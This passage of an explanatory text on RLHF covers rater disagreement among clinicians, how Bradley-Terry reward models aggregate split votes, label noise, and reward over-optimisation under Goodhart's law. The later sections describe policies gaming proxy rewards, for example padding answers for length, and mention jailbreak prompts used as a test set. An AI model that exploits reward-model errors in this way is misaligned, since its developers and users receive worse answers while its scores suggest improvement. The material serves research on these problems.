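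Forum AI does correct for chance. Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts independently label the same material for each of the company's standards for political news. On new test items, agreement (alpha) was 0.83 for sorting sources into six types, 0.72 for whether an answer was neutral, and 0.69 for whether a news outlet was state-controlled. It was 0.65 for the direction of any political lean, just below the company's minimum of 0.67.

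These alphas are mostly higher than the corrected figures for preferences, but the two sets of raters had different tasks. Forum AI's experts applied definitions that the company had already revised to make experts agree. The company also added examples of rare categories, which lowers chance agreement and tends to raise alpha. Experts can also look up some answers, such as who owns a news outlet, which isn't possible when choosing the better of two accurate summaries.

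### The psychiatrist study

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found much lower agreement among three certified psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses about mental health. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users that varied in severity and directness, on subjects from suicidal thoughts and psychosis to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They collected 360 responses, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2.

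The psychiatrists had between 4 and 13 years of clinical experience. In a 90-minute calibration session, they went through the rating scales, scored practice examples and discussed their differences. Each then scored all 360 responses alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. Together they gave 8,640 scores.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Average score: A | B | C |
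|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
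| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is in the poor range. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56, which is fair at best. If other psychiatrists differed as much as these three, a developer would need to average scores from about eight of them to reach an ICC of 0.75 on active listening, and from about 32 to reach it on boundaries.

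Four of the alphas are negative, but only the one for boundaries is clearly below zero. On that factor, psychiatrist C scored 332 of the 360 responses 2, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A scored 4. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. But the ICC for the same factor is slightly positive, which suggests that the psychiatrists weakly agreed on which responses were better and differed mainly in strictness.

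According to the study's abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In the detailed results, they disagreed slightly more about responses that might reinforce hallucinations. Their scores for those responses lay an average of 0.602 points from their mean, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed responses did concern suicide or self-harm. But the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so the psychiatrists disagreed substantially about every subject.

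After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three clinical outlooks:

- Psychiatrist A put safety first. A response that avoided harm generally passed, even if it did little else.
- Psychiatrist B asked whether the response would lead the person to seek help. A safe reply could still fail if it was "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat".
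- Psychiatrist C looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from coherent professional philosophies, and that neither a larger panel nor more discussion would resolve it.

### How far the result generalises

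Only one of the three raters represents each outlook, so Psychiatrist C's low scores could reflect a concern with culture that many psychiatrists share, or just one strict marker. Researchers would need a larger panel to check whether psychiatrists with the same outlook give similar scores. The researchers chose these three partly for their different specialties and orientations, which made disagreement more likely. All three had trained in the United States. The 360 responses make the estimates for these psychiatrists precise, but give little indication of how a fourth would score.

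No psychiatrist scored the same response twice, so the study cannot separate differences between the psychiatrists from each one's own inconsistency. The responses were also mostly good, with all three psychiatrists giving average scores near 4 or above for both kinds of harm. This leaves little variation in the scores, which lowers the ICC. A set with more dangerous responses might have produced higher agreement.

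The article's interpretation of the harm scores also conflicts with its printed scale, on which 5 means no foreseeable harm. Psychiatrist C's averages were above 4.7, so by that scale C found the responses less harmful than the other raters did. The article says C found them the most harmful, and uses this as evidence that C had a single, consistently critical outlook. By the printed scale, C thought the responses were safe but lacking in empathy and clear limits, which is also a coherent position.

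Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which is fair, and ask for replication. Disagreement among psychiatrists is unsurprising. The article cites field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. The clinicians in those trials could examine patients, whereas the three psychiatrists had only a short text.

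### Error, unclear instructions and different views

Suppose two doctors disagree about an answer to the man with the cold. One may have overlooked the unsafe paracetamol limit, an error the doctor will probably correct once a colleague points it out. Or the rubric may ask for "warning symptoms", and one doctor accepts a single symptom while the other expects a full list. Both have followed the rubric, so the developer should reword it. Better wording would not settle the disagreement if one doctor thinks a chatbot should send anyone with a fever to a clinic and the other thinks this would fill clinics with people who have colds.

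The pattern of disagreement can help identify its cause. Careless errors tend to be scattered, and a careless rater who judges the same item again will often give a different verdict. Unclear instructions tend to produce disagreement over one criterion or between two particular labels. Raters with different views consistently differ in the same direction and can explain why. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%, which is hard to attribute to carelessness.

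Raters can also differ consistently because they read an unclear scale differently, and this probably explains part of the dispute over boundaries. On the psychiatrists' scale, a response needed a "clear role statement" to score 4 and at least a partial disclaimer to score 3. C applied this wording almost literally, but A thought it was enough for a chatbot to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy, which is a reasonable view but not what the scale required. A score of 2 meant the response had no disclaimer *and* overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, so a response with no disclaimer that did not overstep fitted none of the levels.

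Raters would probably have disagreed much less if they had answered separate questions about whether the response identifies itself as an AI and whether it recommends professional care. Psychiatrists could still disagree about whether a chatbot should give a disclaimer every time, but the developer could decide that openly instead of leaving it to each rater during scoring.

Raters may also disagree because they lack information. Psychiatrist B pointed out that a response could suit one patient and harm another, and that each rater has to imagine who is receiving it. Two psychiatrists who picture different patients may give different scores even if they agree on how to treat each one. Adding the user's age, history and available support to the test material would show how much disagreement comes from the missing information.

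At Forum AI, Goldfarb and colleagues similarly distinguish unclear standards, which they rewrite, from what they call "reasonable pluralism" among experts. A majority vote can settle the label when experts reasonably disagree, but it does not make the minority wrong.

### What clearer criteria and calibration change

The best evidence on training raters comes from comparing the two OpenAI summarising projects. Agreement between raters and researchers, corrected for chance, was 0.17 in the earlier project and 0.54 in the later one, where Stiennon and colleagues supervised raters more closely. The earlier figure would be 0.28 if the main text of that project's article is right. Agreement among the researchers hardly changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. Closer supervision apparently led raters to agree with researchers about as much as researchers agreed with each other, without making the task less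 subjective. The comparison is rough because the later project also used better models, excluded ties and dismissed its weakest raters.

Discussion raised agreement more than combining independent judgements did. When the researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, their agreement rose from between 65% and 80% to about 95%. Some of that rise must come from noticing mistakes, and some may come from one person giving way to another, but the contribution of each can't be determined from the figure alone. Taking the majority judgement of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

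Detailed criteria may explain why Bentley and colleagues found far more agreement about suicide risk than the psychiatrist study did. Six clinicians at the mental health company Spring Health, working in rotating groups of three, rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. They used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked clearly and directly about suicidal thoughts. Alpha was 0.77, compared with −0.20 to 0.21 for the three psychiatrists. Any two clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time.

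There were other differences besides the form. All six clinicians worked for the company that had developed the test, so they may already have shared habits and policies. They saw whole conversations rather than single responses, and the conversations varied more in quality. They also trained beforehand and received general feedback after every 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.81 for the first 30 conversations and 0.77 for all 90, so the feedback did not raise agreement, though it may have prevented a larger fall.

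Even with the detailed form, the most common disagreement was between opposite ends of the scale, "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". It made up 27.5% of disagreements, or about 5% of all paired ratings. The form's scoring may contribute to this, because the most serious fault a clinician identifies determines the rating. Two clinicians who differ on one item can therefore give opposite ratings.

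In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 11 rounds of clinical review to refine 22 criteria for chatbots' conversations with teenagers. Ten clinicians then reviewed 30 simulated conversations, with three clinicians assigned to each. At least two of the three gave the same judgement in 612 of 658 cases, or 93%. This level of agreement is much easier to reach than it sounds, because two of three raters always agree when there are only two possible verdicts, and would agree by chance 62.5% of the time if there were four equally likely ones. Most of the cases concerned only whether a criterion applied to the conversation, not whether the chatbot had met it.

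A shared rubric does not guarantee agreement either. In *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026), expert reviewers used the same rubric to score 75 "skills", packages of instructions and code that equip AI agents for medical research. The ICC between their scores out of 100 was only 0.30. They also made different release decisions for 64% of the skills, including all 15 for academic writing but only one of the 15 for designing study protocols. Two people shared the role of one reviewer, which may have added to the disagreement.

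None of these studies gave the same experts the same responses with and without clearer criteria, so it is unknown how much clearer criteria affect agreement. Forum AI revises a standard when alpha falls short, but Goldfarb and colleagues report agreement only for the final versions. Agreement can also fall on new material. For state-controlled outlets, alpha was 0.93 on the examples used to tune the judge model and 0.69 on the test set, but both figures are unstable because such outlets were rare.

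Jafari and colleagues object to longer calibration on principle, because experts who discuss cases until they agree may be showing group conformity rather than independent judgement. This objection is strong if the purpose is to find out what psychiatrists think, but weaker if it is to apply a standard that a hospital has already chosen, since the hospital wants its clinicians to follow the same protocol whatever they each prefer. In that case, the developer can train raters to apply the protocol consistently, and should record separately where the raters think it is wrong.

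## What does the model learn when raters disagree?

Suppose ten clinicians compare two answers to the man with the cold, and six choose the first. This split could arise because all ten find the choice hard and each would pick the first answer about six times in ten, or because six firmly prefer the first answer and four firmly prefer the second. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes gives the same scores in both cases, because the Bradley-Terry loss treats every vote as a noisy measurement on one quality scale shared by all raters. The first answer scores 0.41 above the second, and the four votes for the second are treated as random error.

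Training can turn that small gap into a strong preference. If the starting model wrote the two answers equally often, the best policy at β = 0.1 writes the first one 98% of the time. This is sensible if the clinicians were each unsure, because the first answer is probably slightly better. But if they were divided, training has almost eliminated an answer that 40% of them think is right.

### Random error and stable difference

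More labels reduce random error. The vote share in a panel of 10 is typically off by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 in a panel of 1,000, so a large panel can find the better answer even when each rater is unreliable. But if the raters hold different views, a larger panel only measures the split more precisely. Jafari and colleagues made this argument about their three psychiatrists.

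Much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data seems to have causes other than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Leaving aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disputes and looked for causes, sometimes finding several for one pair. Answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, unclear requests in 20% and 22%, and errors such as invented facts in only 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these causes from the texts, so the results show what raters could reasonably have disagreed about, but not whether each rater would make the same choice again.

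*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that repeated scores for the same HelpSteer2 answer often form separate clusters or sit at opposite ends of the scale. If raters shared an opinion and differed only by random error, their scores would more often form a single cluster.

Engineers often call all disagreement among raters "noise". *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, are noisy. It also observes that raters disagree more on ambiguous prompts, so the 39% probably includes differences of view as well as mistakes. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) criticises the assumption behind the word "noise", that dissenting raters are biased or inept.

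The most direct way to tell a rater's error from a stable view is to ask the same rater the same question again later, but researchers very rarely report doing so, according to *Consistency is Key* (2023). Having a few raters per item cannot substitute for this. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that in one dataset with three raters per post, a two-to-one split may just mean that one person misread the post.

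Asking raters for their reasons is also less reliable than it seems, because a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the rater had a firm preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants choose between pairs of chatbot answers and justify their choices. On four trials per participant, the justification page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. They were judging unfamiliar text outside any profession, so a clinician might notice more often.

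### How much does label noise matter?

Random labeling errors should shrink the gaps between rewards without changing their order. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% of labels are then flipped at random, the recorded preference falls to 68% and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. Given enough data, the better answer still scores higher at any error rate below 50%. A smaller gap has the same effect on the policy as a larger β, so the policy moves less.

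Experiments broadly agree. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used a large reward model as the source of correct labels, corrupted a chosen share of them, and trained a small language model on the result with DPO. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of its starting model:

- Below 30% noise, each extra 10 points of noise cost less than 10 points of win rate.
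- Above 40%, the same increase could cost 20 to 30 points.
- At 45%, training still helped slightly.
- At 50%, where the labels carried no information, it did harm.

Three ways of generating label errors did similar damage when the error rate was the same. A stronger KL penalty generally did not help and sometimes hurt. Dropping the lowest-confidence labels helped in realistic conditions.

Accuracy on new comparisons, the usual test of a reward model, can miss damage from noisy labels. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on HH-RLHF with some labels swapped. Swapping 16% of labels halved the smaller model's average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses, and swapping 33% halved the larger model's. Yet swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that 25% random noise lowered accuracy on one public test only from 84.3%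 to 80.4%.

Which pairs raters get wrong matters more than these averages suggest. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Raters in professional fields are also most likely to err on close pairs, such as two polite, well-organised answers, one of which gives the wrong dose. Their errors may lean the same way, as the Bangalore participants' did, and would then not cancel out.

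### Three answers and two groups

When raters fall into stable groups, pooling their comparisons can favor an answer that most of them would have voted against. Suppose clinicians compare three new answers to the man with the cold. Answer A tells him to stay at home and watch for warning symptoms, B tells him to phone a nurse, and C tells him to see a doctor today. Most clinicians want to avoid unnecessary appointments, but a large minority think that a chatbot should never be a patient's only contact.

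| Share of clinicians | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A (home) | B (nurse) | C (doctor) |
| 40% | B (nurse) | C (doctor) | A (home) |

A beats B by 60% to 40%, and beats C by the same margin, so a majority prefers A to each rival. But everyone prefers B to C. The average win rates are therefore:

- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

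If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model then predicts that 42% of clinicians prefer A to B, although 60% actually do. As a result, reinforcement learning favours B, which tells the man to phone a nurse.

This happens because minimizing the loss makes each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. A's predicted rates are 42% against B and 78% against C, which add up to 120%, as do its actual rates of 60% and 60%. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the answers by average win rate.

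Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this in general. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instruction the rater followed or a passing mood. They show that standard preference learning combines judgements across hidden contexts by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average success against all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so real reward models follow the rule only roughly.

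B could be a reasonable choice, since no clinician ranks it last, but the result depends on which answers are compared. If the starting model never wrote C, the clinicians would compare only A and B and prefer A by 60 to 40. A would then get the higher reward, even though nobody's opinion of A or B had changed.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their views. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

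Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if it adds independent random variation, with the same distribution, to the value of each answer, the learned scores rank answers by their average value to raters. That assumption describes ordinary carelessness fairly well, but not two groups that value particular answers differently.

No algorithm can always use comparisons alone to recover the average value raters place on a response. Suppose a piece of advice is worth +3 to half of patients and −1 to the rest, compared with leaving it out, for an average of +1. If the values were +1 and −3 instead, the average would be −1, but patients would still split 50–50 and the votes would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Their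 votes would train it to mention the grants less, which would help most users slightly and harm a few greatly.

### Discretion when principles conflict

Raters who accept the same principles may still choose different answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and cannot sleep. Raters can prefer different replies depending on whether they prioritize accuracy, referring people to experts, or reducing anxiety. The paper calls this latitude *alignment discretion* and compares it to that of a judge who has to weigh one legal principle against another.

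Pairs of answers fall into three cases. In *consensus*, at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other. In *conflict*, principles favour different answers, so the rater has to decide which principles matter more. In *indifference*, no principle favours either answer, so the standard cannot explain the rater's choice.

Buyl and colleagues measured how often each case arises using the 21 seed principles of Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project on learning a model's principles from its users. They had GPT-4o decide which answer each principle favoured in each pair of answers from two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. When the principles agreed on an answer, the human raters chose the other one 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

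The researchers call those choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The raters had not worked from these 21 principles, and GPT-4o decided what each one implied. When GPT-4o acted as a rater, it departed from the consensus less than 1% of the time, as expected, because it was being checked against its own reading of the principles. The 28.9% therefore combines raters' mistakes, GPT-4o's mistakes, and choices made for good reasons that the list left out.

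When principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often each one prevailed and ranked them much as chess ratings rank players. No principle prevailed every time. Reward models trained on the same data reproduced the human ranking fairly well, with 14% to 21% of pairs of principles in a different order. The language models then trained on those rewards had 44% to 71% of pairs in a different order. This suggests that a language model can fail to learn raters' priorities even when its reward model has largely learned them. But the researchers tested the language models on choosing between two answers, whereas RLHF had trained them to write answers, so what they write may follow the raters' priorities more closely.

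### Majority vote and adjudication

Each way of handling the split among the clinicians favours different advice:

| Method | What it favours in the example |
|---|---|
| Pool all the votes | B |
| Take the whole panel's majority on each pair | A |
| Take the majority of three random clinicians on each pair | B |
| Let an adjudicator decide | The adjudicator's choice |
| Avoid any answer that a group ranks last | B |
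| Train a separate model for each group | A for one group, B for the other |
| Reward only unanimous judgements | B over C, with no verdict on A |

Majority voting is simple and removes scattered errors. If the whole panel votes on each pair, A wins. Few projects can afford that, and with three random clinicians per pair, the majority picks A over B only 65% of the time. A's average win rate is then 0.65 and B's is 0.68, so B still gets the higher reward. With five clinicians, A's average is 0.68 and B's is 0.66, so A gets the higher reward. The number of raters per pair usually depends on the budget, and it can change the advice that patients receive.

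A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. In Zhang and colleagues' HelpSteer2 experiments, a reward model trained on majority labels scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed, and 1.34 points apart when they were sharply divided. Training on every individual label generally narrowed these gaps, but the model still failed to distinguish pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on.

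Several answers may also be acceptable at once. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge each answer to locally sensitive questions separately instead of choosing a winner. Three people judged the three answers to each of 107 questions. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing only one would have discarded an answer that most of its judges accepted.

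That figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted 65% at random, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more majority-supported answers. Their written reasons are better evidence. Whatever explains the figure, there is a case for judging acceptability separately, because a professional standard often allows more than one good answer.

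An adjudicator can correct a mistaken majority, but expert reviews are expensive, so *CleanRM* (2026) proposes using a few carefully checked labels to correct a reward model trained on many unreliable ones. This works in principle when a correct label exists. If raters disagree about whether a chatbot should send people to a nurse, the checked label is only the adjudicator's opinion, and the reward model will apply that opinion to every patient.

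### Keeping the disagreement

*Distributional* reward models predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. One version predicts a mean and a spread, and another predicts the probability of each of several possible scores. An answer that divides raters should get a wide range. Zhang and colleagues' distributional models were clearly better than standard reward models at distinguishing pairs of answers that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

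Training the policy still requires a single reward for each answer, so the developer has to decide how to reduce the range to one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious rule, which takes a score near the bottom of the predicted range. They used HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the prompts. A distributional model did so for 32% when the researchers used its average score. When they applied the cautious rule to the same model, the figure fell to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

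Caution makes sense for jailbreaks, but it gives any group with a strong objection nearly a veto. In the clinicians' case, it would rule out A, the majority's first choice. The distributions are also hard to estimate. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot determine the means and spreads a model should predict. For instance, doubling every mean and spread leaves all the model's predicted choices unchanged. Adding rough labels for individual answers, such as good, normal or bad, fixes this.

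Developers can also leave disputed answers out of training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this with two judge models. If the judges strongly disagree about an answer, that answer gets the average reward of its group, so its GRPO advantage is zero. This avoids rewarding a compromise that neither judge supports. But the policy then learns nothing directly from the disputed answers and may keep the starting model's habits.

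Training a separate reward model for each group of raters keeps each group's view coherent. This makes sense when the groups differ in a way that should affect the answer, such as working in countries with different clinical guidelines. Otherwise, a patient has little reason to want advice that depends on which group of clinicians happened to train the chatbot. Separate models also require the developer to record who gave each label, divide already scarce expert data, and leave someone to decide which model each patient gets. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends recording who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently, before deciding how the system should handle the disagreement.

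### Rewarding only points of consensus

A rubric can leave out requirements that raters dispute. The clinicians might all agree that an answer should list warning symptoms and should not recommend antibiotics, even if they disagree about phoning a nurse.

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to medical questions, but uses agreement among language models rather than clinicians. Three models from different companies each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth removes errors, groups criteria that mean the same thing, and keeps only those that all three proposed. Each rubric has up to ten of these, plus two general criteria on accuracy and appropriateness.

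A judge model then scores each criterion +1 if the answer covers it correctly, 0 if the answer omits it and −1 if the answer gets it wrong. The reward is the average of these scores, minus a penalty for excessive length. An error therefore lowers the reward more than an omission does, but an answer with two correct points and one error scores the same as one with one correct point and two omissions.

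To test the rubrics themselves, the researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same 5,166 questions with different sets of criteria, using yes-or-no marking. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, the model scored 23.6 to 26.0 when trained with criteria from a single model and 32.7 with consensus criteria. Marking errors at −1 raised the score to 36.4, and the full method, which also broke ties, reached 39.0. Two medical experts, who did not know where the criteria came from, each rated 99.3% of the consensus criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. The experts reviewed only 17 questions, and the researchers trained each version only once.

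Consensus also had drawbacks. With yes-or-no marking, the consensus-trained model's score on a general test of following instructions fell to 45.3, compared with more than 80 for the models trained on single-source criteria. Breaking ties restored most of the lost score. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that three models can share an error, and that requiring unanimity discards useful criteria that only one or two propose, which might well include a criterion about a rare but dangerous complication.

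A consensus rubric doesn't remove discretion either. When all eight answers to a question earned the same reward, a judge model compared them in pairs and could use considerations outside the rubric. If clinicians had agreed on every criterion except the one about the nurse, the judge could settle that dispute.

### Should a professional body decide?

One argument is that a medical college or regulator should settle such questions, rather than raters or developers. It can consult widely, publish its reasons and revise its decision, and doctors already work under its guidance. The theorem on hidden context supports part of this. If raters' votes cannot show whether advice does more good than harm on average, the decision must rest on evidence and authority from elsewhere. Once the college or regulator has ruled that antibiotics are wrong for a cold, a developer can treat contrary labels as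 errors, no matter how many raters gave them.

The argument is weaker for questions the profession has left open. Professional bodies move slowly, differ between countries and rarely write rules for a chatbot's tone. Their guidance also needs interpretation. Buyl and colleagues argue that written principles alone do not control a model, because the result depends on how raters and developers interpret them and how algorithms apply them. They want developers to document these choices and open them to review, as courts do with judges' decisions.

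If the body accepts both staying at home and phoning a nurse, the developer can give answers A and B the same reward. The best policy then produces them in the same ratio as the starting model did. That ratio comes from earlier training, so the developer should check it too.

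## Why can more training against the reward make answers worse?

Suppose the clinicians now agree, and a developer has trained a reward model on their verdicts on answers to the man with the cold. The model's score is a *proxy reward*, an estimate of what the clinicians would say about answers they haven't seen. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer. Later, the score often keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Training past that point is called *over-optimisation*. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

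### Why training finds the errors

A reward model overrates some answers and underrates others. Over a random sample these errors largely cancel, so the reward model can look accurate. But training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

Suppose the policy writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If true quality and the reward model's error are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the winner will on average score about 3.5 points above a typical answer, but only about 1.8 of those points will reflect higher quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that under assumptions like these the gain divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances.

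With random error of this kind, each extra point of score still brings some extra quality, so training improves answers less than the score suggests but doesn't make them worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy moving towards answers unlike any the raters judged. If the longer answer was nearly always the better one in the raters' comparisons, the reward model learns to score length highly and has no data to show where that stops being true. If clinicians preferred answers listing five warning symptoms to answers listing none, the reward model may score an answer listing fifty higher still. Longer answers may also have been better only because informative answers tend to be longer, in which case padding raises the score without improving the answer.

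### Measuring the rise and fall

Finding where quality peaks takes a very large number of fresh judgements at many points in training, which is too expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues, who made the first systematic measurement, replaced the human with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, and optimised policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could score new answers without human judges, they could track both the gold and proxy scores as optimisation progressed.

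The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, and for reinforcement learning it followed a simple formula:

gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and the starting policy's reward counts as zero. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, chosen here for illustration, the curve looks like this:

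| KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

Quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to its starting level by about 148. More than half of the possible gain comes in the first unit of divergence.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α. In the illustration, cutting β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to about 106 and raises it from 1.79 to 3.09, so a modest improvement in the reward model allows much more training before quality falls. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy five times larger gained less from training because it started out better, but its quality peaked at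 almost the same divergence.

Developers use a KL penalty partly to prevent this problem, but Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a policy trained with the penalty was no better than one that had moved the same distance without it. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty protects a model only when the developer has chosen a weight that stops it near the peak gold score, and the developer can't locate that peak from the proxy score.

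These experiments treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so they could not show the effects of errors in human judgements. The gold and proxy models also came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may have resembled each other more than a reward model resembles a clinician.

### The same curve without a reward model

DPO can show the same decline, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on Reddit summaries, using models of three sizes and seven penalty weights. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, and the models' win rates rose and then fell in the same way. The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the results well, with win rates in place of the gold reward.

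Most runs with a loose limit on divergence peaked in quality within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, so a developer who routinely trains for a full pass may train well past the peak. The usual training statistics did not reveal the decline. Among models of the same size, there was no discernible relation between how accurately a policy's implied rewards predicted the raters' choices and how good its summaries were. Discouraging long summaries changed the shape of the curve, but quality still declined.

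Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose one clinician prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and the starting model produces both equally often. A policy that produces each half the time minimises the DPO loss. So does a policy that gives A and B the same tiny probability and puts nearly all the rest on a third answer that nobody has judged.

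### How much do more comparisons buy?

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of more data. A re-examination from September 2026 offers one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n random answers lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and the data cannot identify anything better than that. While K is the smaller quantity, letting the policy move further helps. Once log M is smaller, further movement brings only the risk of over-optimisation.

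The safe distance depends on the data used to train the reward, and it grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. In the law's simplest form, doubling a set of 10,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by less than 4%. A team that can afford 10,000 more judgements from clinicians should therefore consider whether the money would do more good elsewhere, for example in checking the labels it already has.

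Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The law accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, even when a third of the labels were wrong. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

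They picked the best of up to 8,192 sampled answers, or reweighted those samples to imitate training, but did not train any policies against the proxies. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than picking the best sample to get the same improvement, so a limit worked out by sampling won't transfer directly to PPO or GRPO. The study also did not use human preferences. It predicts how high the peak can be, but does not change the earlier explanation of the fall.

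### When the reward comes from a rubric

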